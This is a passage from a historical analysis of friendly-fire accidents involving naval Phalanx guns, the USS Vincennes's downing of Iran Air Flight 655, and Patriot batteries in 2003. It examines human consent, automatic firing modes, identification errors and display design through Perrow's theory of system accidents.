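The time available depends on the length of the tow cable, which the two countries disagreed about. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that American officials put the target about 2.5 miles behind the jet, while a Japanese official said the cable was 100 m long. The aircraft was flying at 340 knots (about 175 m/s), so the target would have reached any given point about 23 seconds after the aircraft with the longer cable, or about 0.6 seconds after it with the shorter one.

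Twenty-three seconds is long enough to let the aircraft pass and then release the gun. If the shorter figure for the cable, 100 m, is correct, a slight error in timing or aim could have been enough to hit the aircraft. The Japanese investigators blamed two officers, but in that case the people who planned the exercise also deserve some of the blame.

The accident arose from the interaction of the officer's order, the gun and an aircraft that flew ahead of the real target. The War Zone reports that the real target carried reflective material to make it easier to lock on to, but a jet flying toward the ship at 700 feet is also a good target for Phalanx. This interaction was easy to foresee, and the planners included a step for identifying the aircraft first because they understood the risk. It was a component failure accident, and the component that failed was a procedure.

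The officials' early remarks do hint at a limited understanding of the process, one of Perrow's features of complexity. They apparently believed that the software had a safeguard protecting the tow plane, but either there was none or it did not work in the circumstances. If the ship's officers shared that belief, they may have seen less need to wait for confirmation, though the investigators' published finding does not mention such a belief.

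### The last layer works

The Gravely's close call in the Red Sea shows Phalanx doing the job its designers intended. EurAsian Times' *US Navy’s 4,000 Rounds-A-Minute Phalanx Gun Shoots Down Houthi Missile* quotes the U.S. command's statement that the Houthis fired a single missile at about 11:30 p.m. and that it caused no injuries or damage. A senior defense official told Military Times that the incident did not reflect more sophisticated Houthi attacks.

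Whatever delayed the intercept did not disable the gun, which is the practical benefit of a last layer that can find and track targets by itself. If Phalanx had depended entirely on the radar picture used by the ship's long-range missiles, one missed detection could have defeated both.

With so little time left, the gun was probably in automatic mode. One success is limited evidence, however, and it came against a single missile over the sea, the simplest case for the gun. It shows little about how Phalanx behaves when friendly ships and aircraft are close.

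### The same gun on land

On land, friendly aircraft and people are almost always nearby. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* traces a land-based counter-rocket, artillery and mortar system, called C-RAM or Centurion, to the naval gun. The U.S. Army used C-RAM to defend bases in Iraq. Helicopters and transport aircraft fly in and out of such bases, and rounds that miss may come down on a town.

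The Army changed the ammunition and the procedure for C-RAM. The naval gun fires solid armor-piercing rounds, which fall into the sea if they miss. C-RAM fires explosive rounds that destroy themselves in the air. Software blocks the gun from firing into sectors around friendly aircraft that the system is tracking. Before authorizing an engagement, an operator checks that the incoming object is a rocket or mortar shell and that no friendly aircraft is in the way.

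The Army has time for this extra check because rockets and mortar shells often spend ten seconds or more in the air, and separate radars around the base can detect them soon after launch. A ship's crew facing a missile at the edge of Phalanx's range has much less time.

These precautions loosen the coupling but add connections. C-RAM needs the outside radars, a control center and a current picture of friendly aircraft, any of which can be wrong. A no-fire sector protects a helicopter only if the system has the helicopter's correct position. The land version is therefore less linear than the naval gun but probably safer around aircraft, so a more complex system is not necessarily more dangerous.

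### Counting the neighbors

The gun alone fits the description of a linear system well. None of the three accidents required an obscure chain of events inside the mounting. If the Jarrett's gun malfunctioned, the malfunction was a single fault with an immediate and visible result. The El Paso's gun may have worked as intended, and the Yugiri's fired after an officer gave the order too early.

In all three cases, though, the victims were another ship, another ship's crew, or the aviators of an allied aircraft. Whether Phalanx belongs to a linear system depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A lone destroyer with a gun in automatic mode is tightly coupled and linear. In a formation, nearby ships launch chaff, fly aircraft and move across the gun's line of fire, which can change what it shoots at or what it hits. Those interactions are still few enough to list in advance. A commander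 can clear the area behind a target, tell other crews before launching chaff, or keep the gun in manual mode while friendly aircraft are near.

Phalanx has also become more connected to other systems on its own ship. The National Academies describe the original gun as completely autonomous and report that the Navy later integrated it with the Ship Self-Defense System and some Aegis systems. The Ship Self-Defense System combines data from the ship's radars, its receivers for enemy radar signals and its IFF equipment into shared tracks. In automatic mode, it can fire weapons, jam an enemy's radar and launch chaff. This integration gives the gun identification data it lacked on its own and lets one computer coordinate chaff with gunfire on the same ship. However, a mistaken track from elsewhere on the ship could now direct the gun. Integration also would not have prevented the Jarrett's accident,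 because the chaff came from a different ship.

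## Why did the Vincennes shoot down an airliner when its computers worked?

On July 3, 1988, the U.S. cruiser Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing about 290 people. The crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending toward the ship, but the aircraft was an Airbus A300 climbing along its usual route from Bandar Abbas in southern Iran to Dubai. Phalanx can hit the wrong target partly because it checks so little. The Vincennes, however, had a far better radar, a room full of specialists and several minutes to check the target, and its captain gave the order to fire.

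Most of the evidence comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the report of an inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty. The ship's computers had recorded radar data, IFF replies and many of the operators' button presses, so Fogarty could compare the crew's memories with these records. The two differed on the points that mattered most.

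### How Aegis divides the work

The Aegis SPY-1 radar has fixed antennas that steer their beams electronically, so it can search the sky and track many objects at once. Command and decision computers store an identity for each track and exchange tracks with other ships over a data link. Weapons control computers match targets to missiles and to illuminators, the radars whose energy reflects off the target and guides the missile in its final seconds.

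In the Vincennes's combat information center, the captain and his senior officers faced large screens that showed each track as a symbol on a map, with a line for its course and speed. These screens could not show altitude. To find it, an operator had to select the track and read a number from a small display at his console, which also listed the track's range, speed and IFF replies. Operators passed on what they saw over shared voice circuits. The captain's main adviser on the air picture sat beside him, while a less experienced officer, the anti-air warfare coordinator, worked at a console farther away.

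A crew can also enter doctrine statements, which are if-then rules that set in advance which tracks Aegis will query, label, flag or engage. One statement in force on July 3 had the computers send an IFF query once a minute to every track between 5 nautical miles away and a set outer limit. (Distances in this account are in nautical miles, each 1.85 km.) Another labeled an unknown aircraft "assumed enemy" if it was at least 30 miles away, above 55,000 feet and flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots.

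No airliner fits that second rule. An operator gave Flight 655 the same label anyway, because a regional order required U.S. ships to treat every track from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy." General George Crist, the head of U.S. Central Command, later had that guidance corrected.

### Who had to consent

Aegis has the usual manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes. It can launch a missile without a person's consent only in automatic mode, where the firing doctrine determines which tracks it engages.

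Fogarty's report does not name the mode in use, but the button presses rule out automatic firing at Flight 655. Only the captain, William Rogers, and his tactical action officer had authority to release weapons. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05 Greenwich time. Three seconds later, the anti-air warfare coordinator selected the Standard missile. Another operator then obtained an illuminator, asked the coordinator to confirm the order aloud, and pressed "firing authorize" at 06:54:19. The first missile launched at 06:54:22.

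The shot needed actions by three people over 17 seconds, and the software enforced the order of the steps. In the two minutes before the launch, the missile operator requested an illuminator more than 20 times, and the computer rejected each request because the coordinator had not completed his part. The coordinator, who had not finished qualifying for the job, kept pressing "engage" when the computer was prompting him to choose a weapon. One of the ship's two Phalanx guns was out of order, and the other was in automatic mode with a "hold fire" setting that kept it from shooting.

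### Seven minutes

Rogers was already fighting Iranian small boats. They had fired toward the ship's helicopter that morning, and the Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery had gone after them. The two ships opened fire at 06:43. Four minutes later, Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military and civilian aircraft shared.

The Vincennes had never been in combat. During the fight, a round jammed in its forward gun, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other one. Books and loose equipment fell from the desks and consoles in the combat information center. Most of the captain's attention was on the boats.

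The recorded flight was uneventful until the missiles arrived:

| Time (GMT) | Distance from ship | Recorded altitude | Events aboard the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles | 900 ft | The radar detects the aircraft, and an operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 44 miles | 2,500 ft | The aircraft's track number changes from 4474 to 4131 |
| 06:50 | 34 miles | 6,160 ft | An operator reports a military IFF reply and a possible F-14 |
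| 06:51 | 29 miles | 7,000 ft | The ship tells its commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns |
| 06:52 | 20 miles | About 10,000 ft | Rogers holds fire, and the warnings continue |
| 06:53 | 16 miles | 11,230 ft | The captain will soon hear that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles | 12,950 ft | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles | 13,500 ft | The first missile hits |

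The false identification began with a single IFF reply. IFF equipment can query an aircraft in several modes, including Mode II, which only military aircraft answer, and Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. Flight 655 replied in Mode III throughout, with the code 6760. The command and decision computers queried it in Mode II every minute but never recorded a reply in that mode.

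The identification operator had a separate IFF panel, however. It displayed replies from a limited band of distances, called a range gate, and he had to move the gate by hand. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The aircraft's symbol moved toward the ship while the gate stayed near the airport. A Mode II reply with the code 1100 then appeared on his panel. Naval intelligence associated that code with Iranian F-14s, so he announced an F-14. Fogarty concluded that the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at the airport, but nobody has verified the source.

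A signal from the ground should not normally have reached the ship. The airport was around 80 km away, and by the radar horizon formula, an antenna 20 m above the water can detect a transponder 4 m above the ground from up to about 27 km away. But that morning a layer of air near the surface was bending radio waves along the sea, so they travelled much farther than usual. The false F-14 identification probably required the weather, a parked aircraft and a manual range gate to coincide.

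Another operator queried the airliner again and received only a Mode III reply. Iranian military aircraft also used that mode, so the reply did not show that the plane was civilian. Several of the crew also remembered hearing the ship's signals intelligence team report an F-14. The team denied making the report, though Fogarty thought they had probably given the first alert.

The flight schedule could have corrected the mistake. The identification operator checked it when the track first appeared but did not find Flight 655. Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, attributes this in *The Fog of War* to the dark room, a difference in time zones and the flight's 27-minute delay in departing. At 06:51, an officer stood up and told Captain Rogers that the contact was possibly a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to show he had heard.

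### One number, two aircraft

The change in track number may have caused a second confusion. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474. The frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft as 4131, and the computers on the Vincennes correctly merged the two tracks under 4131. About three minutes later, the British destroyer Manchester used 4474 on the data link for a friendly military aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away.

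According to Cox, Rogers asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. This was true of the distant aircraft, a U.S. Navy jet returning to its carrier. The exchange does not appear in Fogarty's timeline, and Fogarty concluded that no tracks had been mixed up on the data link. But Fogarty's own data partly support Cox. When an operator on the Vincennes briefly selected 4474, it was traveling at 448 knots. Flight 655 never exceeded about 385 knots, yet two crew members later remembered it at 445 or 450.

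The reused number probably cannot explain all the reports of descent. It seems to have disappeared from the ship's system by about 06:53:40, and most of the reports that reached the captain came after 06:53:45. At most, confusion with the distant jet could have led one operator to believe the airliner was descending, and others then repeated it.

### A descent that never happened

Captain Rogers heard correct ranges and altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then an enlisted operator, the tactical information coordinator, began to report that the altitude was falling. He repeated this whenever the voice circuit was free because he worried that the senior officers were forgetting about the aircraft, and toward the end he was shouting. About 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports, Rogers decided to fire.

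The operator's display would have shown the altitude rising. Fogarty suggests that the operator may have called out only ranges, which others heard as altitudes, or confused the two numbers on his display. The range was falling by a mile about every ten seconds, so either mistake could have made the airliner seem to be descending. The captain's air adviser could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him, but he told investigators that he had trusted the men making the reports and had no reason to doubt them.

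Three others agreed that the aircraft was descending, but it isn't clear that they reached that conclusion independently. One man who reported hearing of a sudden drop had a console that did not display altitude.

The crew's memories are unreliable here. Several men placed the aircraft at about 7,800 feet around the time of the launch, and the ship's first detailed report gave that figure, but the aircraft was above 12,900 feet. The wreckage fell through 7,800 feet about half a minute after the missiles hit, so Fogarty concluded that one operator had remembered the wreckage's altitude.

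### Warnings without a reply

The Vincennes and the Sides broadcast about ten warnings on military and international distress frequencies. The crew took the lack of a reply as a sign of hostile intent, but an unanswered radio call is as ambiguous as an unanswered IFF query. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* calls it doubtful that the pilot heard the warnings, since he was probably listening to air traffic control during a busy climb.

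The ships could not easily call the pilot on another frequency, because each had a single VHF radio, which it kept on the international distress frequency and which could take an hour to reset. An airliner pilot who heard a warning addressed to an "Iranian F-14" would also have had little reason to answer it. Even a warning that reached the right pilot could be dangerous. A few weeks earlier, a British Airways crew had turned as the frigate Halyburton directed and nearly collided with another civilian aircraft.

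Rogers also ordered his crew to aim an illuminator at the aircraft. A military pilot's equipment might have detected it, but an airliner normally has no such equipment. In any case, the recorded refusals suggest that the Vincennes did not assign an illuminator until after Rogers had turned the firing key. The air adviser nevertheless remembered the aircraft veering toward the Elmer Montgomery after Rogers gave the order, so he seems to have seen a reaction to illumination that had not yet begun.

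### What the Sides made of the same aircraft

The Sides had a simpler radar, but its captain, David Carlson, correctly decided that the aircraft was not a threat. Fogarty's report lists his reasons: the aircraft would not pass close to the Sides, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, this one was emitting no radar signals, and earlier flights had followed a similar pattern. Carlson noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane.

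Two of the reasons would have applied even to an F-14. Cox goes further and writes that Carlson identified the contact as a civilian airliner because it kept climbing and did not react when the Sides aimed its missile radar at it. Two of his crew did identify it as a regular passenger flight, and they remembered telling the ship's tactical action officer, who did not recall hearing them.

This comparison reflects badly on the Vincennes, but the two ships faced different conditions. The airliner was flying toward the Vincennes and would pass the Sides at a distance. The Sides was not shooting at boats or swerving to aim a jammed gun. A mistake about an F-14 would have put Rogers's ship in more danger than Carlson's. Still, the Sides shows that the evidence for an ordinary climb was available and that a crew could interpret it under some pressure.

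Carlson did not pass on his conclusion because, according to Cox, he assumed that Aegis was giving the Vincennes a better picture than his own. His confidence in the better radar thus deprived the Vincennes of a second opinion that might have saved the airliner.

### Accurate data on a poor display

*The System That Brought Down Flight 655*, published in Harper's in September 1988, blamed Aegis itself. It claimed that the system had mistaken an Airbus for a much smaller F-14, miscalculated the plane's altitude and determined that the plane was descending when it was climbing.

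The recorded data contradict the claims about altitude and descent. The radar and the aircraft's transponder both showed a steady climb. A Navy laboratory extracted this evidence, which is a reason for caution, but witnesses on the Sides also reported rising altitudes and a civilian IFF code. The ship's radar operators could not distinguish an Airbus from an F-14 by size. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types.

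Fogarty found that the Aegis combat system as a whole was "working exceptionally well" that day, though some parts had faults. A later check of the ship's IFF antenna found that one of its 16 components had no output. Fogarty's evidence indicated that this fault was not significant, though it might have allowed occasional replies from unintended directions. One console was out of order, and the main voice circuit degraded under heavy use, partly because operators who should not have been on it were using it. None of these faults altered the recorded track of Flight 655.

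Fogarty also wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computers' output. This implies that the radar's information was accurate but became less so before it reached him, even though the ship had the most advanced displays in the fleet.

The design of the displays helps explain the mistake. A single altitude reading does not show whether an aircraft is climbing or descending, so an operator had to remember an earlier number and compare it with the current one. Captain Rogers's large screen did not show altitude, so nothing on it contradicted the reports he was hearing, and it did not help him judge the aircraft's route. The airway was 20 miles wide, but his air adviser's screen drew it as a single line. Flight 655 was about 3 miles from the center, well inside the airway, but Rogers thought this was unusual for a commercial flight.

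Crowe recommended that the Navy make it easier to separate vital information from the rest and consider displaying "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. Fogarty wanted an option to show altitude on those screens, and he wanted the range gate to follow the selected track automatically. Critics have since traced the display faults to the way the Navy bought its software.

The system could therefore work correctly and its design still contribute to the accident. The radar measured the airliner's position and altitude correctly, and the displays met their specification, but the specification did not require them to make a climb obvious to a captain during a gun battle. Dulac and colleagues argue that accidents can happen without a failed component, and their point fits this case better than it fits any of the Phalanx accidents.

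### Several small errors

Rochlin (1990), in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*, treats the shootdown as a failure of control in a complex, large-scale military system. On this view, minor errors in different parts of the system, rather than any single mistake, brought down the airliner. The errors combined and seemed to confirm one another, and the crew lost control of the situation as a result.

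The recorded events fit this reading closely. The range gate would have done no harm without the unusual radio conditions, and the stray reply would have mattered less if the operator had found the flight on his schedule. The Vincennes had also sailed to within a mile of the airway's center. An airliner on that route would fly almost straight toward the ship, but its steady approach looked like an attack to the crew.

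Perrow's features of complexity were also present. Nobody on the Vincennes could see the aircraft well enough to identify it, so everyone depended on indirect information. The voice circuit was a common-mode connection, because one mistaken report on it reached most of the people who might otherwise have disagreed. The identification operator apparently did not realize that his panel was still receiving replies from the airport. Fogarty recommended that the Navy review its training on that equipment.

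The F-14 label also passed through a feedback loop. An operator attached it to the track on the large screens, and the ship then reported an F-14 to the regional commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less. He agreed that the Vincennes could fire if the aircraft ignored its warnings. Less had no usable live data link and could not check the identification, so he based his approval on what the Vincennes had told him. Those who heard his approval could easily have taken it as support from someone with a wider view.

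A 1992 Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Systematic analysis of complex dynamic systems*, likewise offers organizational and contextual factors as an alternative to explanations based on stress. For example, Rogers had moved his best air-defense officer to the seat beside him, which gave him an adviser he trusted but left an inexperienced coordinator in charge of the consoles. The adviser also had to handle radio reports to other commands. Crist concluded that the change had removed a double check on the information reaching the captain.

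### Stress, expectation and an aggressive captain

The opposing view is that the system gave the crew what they needed and the crew misused it. Before the report was released, the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* reported that Navy investigators blamed the crew's nerves following the gun battle. The sailors had trained on Aegis for a year, including in simulated combat, but had never been in real combat before.

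Fogarty called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the gap between the data and the testimony. They suggested "scenario fulfillment," in which people convinced of what is happening unconsciously distort new information to fit that belief. The crew had reason to expect an attack. Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas about a week earlier, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the Fourth of July weekend. The year before, an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked the U.S. frigate Stark.

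Their experience with radio challenges also suggested that a challenged aircraft was probably military. In the previous month, U.S. ships in the region had issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial ones. But at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through a single control center in the area in one week that July, so an aircraft over the Gulf was quite likely an airliner.

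Expectation best explains the false reports of a descent, and it also accounts for the aircraft's supposed reaction to an illuminator that was not yet in use. It does much less to explain the original IFF error, which a calm operator could have made by leaving the range gate where it was. Stress also did not cause the flight's late departure or the absence of altitude from the large screens.

Cox puts more of the blame on Rogers. By his account, the ship was known as a "robo-cruiser," partly for its technology and partly for Rogers's aggressive handling. That morning Rogers had taken the ship 50 miles from its assigned station before a superior ordered him back. When the helicopter reported that it was under fire, he turned around at full speed and followed the boats into Iranian waters. Cox thinks the boats' short burst of fire was probably a warning.

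Fogarty concluded that Rogers had applied the rules of engagement properly, and nobody up the chain of command recommended discipline. Cox's criticism of how the ship got into that position is still persuasive. If Rogers had left the boats alone, he would have had more attention for the air picture and might not have been in the airway. The criticism is less persuasive about the shot itself. Rogers had told Less that he would fire at 20 miles, but he let the aircraft pass that point because he could detect no radar signals from it. If he had been determined to shoot down an F-14, he could have fired then, about two minutes before he did.

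### Did the errors matter?

Both explanations assume that the crew's mistakes changed the outcome, but Crowe was not convinced. He argued that an unidentified aircraft had taken off from a partly military airfield during a gunfight, headed straight for the ship and ignored its warnings. Without the false F-14 report, the aircraft would still have been an "assumed hostile" contact, and Crowe thought Rogers would probably have treated it the same way. He also doubted that the reports of descent had been decisive.

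If Crowe was right, the Vincennes shootdown was not a system accident in any important sense. Anyone could have foreseen that a warship following those rules, in a gunfight beneath a busy airway, might shoot down an airliner that did not answer its warnings.

Crist reviewed the same evidence and thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal." Captain Rogers's decision to hold fire at 20 miles supports this view. He was evidently still uncertain then, and the main new information he received afterward was that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed. Fogarty himself identified altitude as one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent. If Rogers had heard that the aircraft was passing 12,000 feet and still climbing, he might well have waited.

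The shootdown therefore comes much closer to Perrow's system accident than the Phalanx cases do. The errors were small, the people who made one could not fully see the others, and their combination would have been hard to predict. The captain's aggressiveness and the crew's stress are parts of this explanation more than alternatives to it. But the complexity lay mainly in how the Vincennes handled information, since the crew of the Sides observed the same airliner without the same confusion.

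### Why consent did not slow the shot

Fogarty calculated that Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. Crist estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, once the aircraft was nearing 10 miles. By either estimate, the crew had much more time than Phalanx allows. An officer could have read the altitude twice, a few seconds apart, and seen that it was rising.

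The deadline also depended on the identification. Rogers worried that an F-14 might carry Maverick missiles, which have a range of up to 13 miles, and he knew that his own missiles became less effective inside 10 miles. According to Cox, the Navy had no confirmed intelligence that Iran had modified its F-14s to carry such missiles. An F-14 with only bombs would have had to come within 2 miles to attack, about another minute's flight from where the missiles hit Flight 655. The wrong identification made the aircraft look hostile, and it also made the time seem shorter, which discouraged the checks that would have exposed the mistake.

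A shot that needs human consent can be almost as tightly coupled as an automatic one. Each approval on the Vincennes was in theory a buffer, but the people giving it relied on the same label and voice reports. Once they accepted that an F-14 was attacking, the remaining steps followed in a fixed order. Another approver would not have helped without a reason to look at the evidence again.

Whether automatic mode would have spared the airliner depends on the firing rule. A rule that required a Mode II reply or a descent would not have fired, because the computers had no record of either, but one that covered every approaching "assumed enemy" would probably have fired sooner than the crew did. The Vincennes is better evidence against treating consent as an independent check when the person giving it only accepts someone else's identification. The missile operator authorized the launch 14 seconds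 after Rogers turned the key, and the ship's computers held the correct altitude throughout that time.

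## Why did Patriot batteries shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

Patriot batteries shot down friendly jets in 2003 because their computers labeled the jets as missiles and the crews believed them. The mistake aboard the Vincennes had begun with the crew, who got the airliner's altitude wrong even though the ship's computers had it right. In the first two weeks of the invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between those two incidents, a U.S. Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it.

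The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reported that no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, wrote that Patriot's role in the war was to stop short-range ballistic missiles. Crews could also fire on anti-radiation missiles in self-defense, but they had no air defense role, so each crew that fired thought its target was a missile.

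### Inside a battery

A Patriot battery has a radar, a group of launchers and a control station, which is a compartment on a truck where two soldiers sit side by side in front of screens. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, describes their roles in a battery he accompanied for a Texas television station. The tactical control officer sat on the right and had to make the decisions. The tactical control assistant sat on the left and used a joystick to "hook" a target, which starts the process of identifying it.

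The screens show each track's identity as an icon on a digital map. A vice president of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, told the Los Angeles Times that during a battle both soldiers have the same display and work together to confirm targets. Two people can catch a slip that one would miss, but a misidentified track has the same wrong icon on both screens.

A tactical director at the battalion's coordination center can order its batteries to prepare or fire.

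In 2003 the Patriot launchers carried two kinds of interceptor. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) explains that the older PAC-2 explodes near its target, while the newer PAC-3 has to strike it. A PAC-2 destroyed the Tornado, and two PAC-3s destroyed the F/A-18. The PAC-3 switches on its own radar seeker as it nears the target, and can then steer toward whatever the seeker finds.

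### How an aircraft gets a missile's label

Patriot's computers calculate each object's altitude, speed and path to tell aircraft from missiles and one type of missile from another. For a ballistic missile, they also estimate where it was launched and where it will land. Patriot infers what an object is from how it moves, and Phalanx applies a similar test to anything that approaches a ship.

For anti-radiation missiles, the software also used IFF. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry into the first shootdown, explains that Patriot identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide.

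Broad criteria for identifying missiles make the system less likely to miss an unfamiliar one, but they also match more of the ways an ordinary jet can fly. A designer cannot avoid this trade-off, and the right balance depends on how many missiles and how many friendly jets are in the air, which the designer does not know.

A crew that doubted a target's label could check it. Riggs describes a key that called up "track amplification data," which would show whether the target was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. As with the altitude on the Vincennes, the crew had to request this information.

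### What the two modes permit

According to a 1997 Army manual, *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, Patriot fires only on the operator's command in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator overrides it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, adds that an operator can abort a missile in flight.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the Army for decades, considers its automatic mode mostly all-or-nothing. Once it is on, the operator has few ways to influence an engagement other than stopping it. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are many other aircraft.

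When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when batteries had to engage Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley accepts that ballistic missile engagements are too fast and complicated for an operator to control each step. But he objects that the Army then relied on automatic mode without thinking enough about the different surroundings.

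In 2003, crews could set the automatic mode for a particular kind of target, such as ballistic missiles. The Army has since restricted this mode further. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a later Army manual under which crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of fratricide. Crews still typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode.

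That rule protects an aircraft only if the software classifies it as an aircraft. The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, so the rule by itself would not have required manual mode for either.

### The Tornado

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair of British jets returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot missile hit it at 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, which was still March 22 in London, so accounts give both dates. The pilot had just begun his descent and was at 17,938 feet. He and his navigator died instantly.

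The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence, their screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. The system queried the track by IFF and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

A minute is much longer than Phalanx allows, and probably long enough to call up the track's speed, but it would not have felt long to soldiers who believed a missile was about to hit their radar. As on the Vincennes, the crew faced a deadline because the aircraft had been misidentified. The British board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew's training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

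The board listed eight contributory factors, involving both the battery and the aircraft. It thought the criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. The battery was also working largely alone because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighboring battery. The board thought a better view of the surrounding air traffic would have made the crew more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

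The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, was working. All coalition aircraft used Mode 1, which is unencrypted, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery, perhaps partly because of the missing data link. The board counted the lack of codes as a contributory factor, though the codes would have helped only if the Tornado could still answer in Mode 1.

The Tornado's transponder probably had a fault. Ground crew had tested its Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches at the proper times, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any IFF query during the mission. The board thought the most likely explanation was a power failure of a kind that might not trigger a cockpit warning. Crews had a procedure for returning without IFF, but they could follow it only if they knew that their IFF had failed.

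The planners who wrote the return route had also not allowed for the position of the Patriot batteries. The Tornado followed the published speeds and heights, which put it on a path that matched the software's criteria for a missile.

### How many checks failed?

Scharre stresses that the battery in the Tornado accident was in a semi-automatic mode and that an operator approved the shot. He counts three independent failures: the software misidentified the target, IFF did not work, and the operator accepted the wrong identification. In his account, any one or two of these would have been manageable.

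The three checks were not fully independent. The lack of an IFF reply was one of the criteria for classifying a target as a missile, and the British board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the misclassification and the engagement. The silent transponder therefore removed the first check and contributed to the failure of the second. The operator then relied on the software's classification, so the third check largely repeated the first two.

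This makes the accident easier to explain but less reassuring. If three independent checks each fail once in a hundred times, all three will fail together once in a million. But if the second and third nearly always fail when the first does, all three will fail together close to once in a hundred times. These rates are invented, but the gap would be large at any low failure rate.

The American and British findings differ in emphasis. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the U.S. inquiry concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement. The inquiry attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew. Ivor Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the Patriot battery's misidentification was the immediate cause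 but that "no single cause was to blame." Unlike the American announcement, the British board criticized the rules of engagement, which had allowed a crew that followed them to shoot down a friendly aircraft.

### The F-16

On March 24, the day after the Tornado's loss, an F-16 was flying about 30 miles south of Najaf when a Patriot radar locked on to it. The pilot fired a high-speed anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar. Nobody was hurt, according to the U.S. command's statement in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*.

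Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot probably knew a surface-to-air missile radar was tracking him but not whose it was. Coyle thought the pilot had done the right thing. The Defense Science Board also reports that the pilot believed the battery was an enemy missile site.

Patriot radars locked onto allied aircraft more than once. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth on several crews who treated the Patriot as a threat and had to drop chaff, maneuver hard and call the radar planes to get it to break its lock.

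Events on the ground are less certain. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims that the battery's crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, nobody could have vetoed a shot. But the article cites no source for this, and the official statements do not mention it.

FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet* reports that the U.S. command called the Tornado and F-16 incidents "separate and distinct." They had different triggers, and only the first ended with a Patriot launch. But in both, a friendly aircraft and a Patriot battery could not recognize each other, and the side that fired used a weapon it was allowed to use in self-defense. The F-16 fired an anti-radiation missile, so a Patriot crew that had seen it coming would have been right to label it as one.

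### A safety measure after the Tornado

The Army changed its procedures before the next accident. Hawley explains that commanders ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready status. The commanders apparently wanted a "second look" at each target before firing.

A battery in this arrangement had two settings, and what it did with a track labeled as a ballistic missile depended on both:

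| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| **Semi-automatic mode** | Does not fire | Waits for the operator's consent |
| **Automatic mode** | Does not fire | Fires unless an operator stops it |

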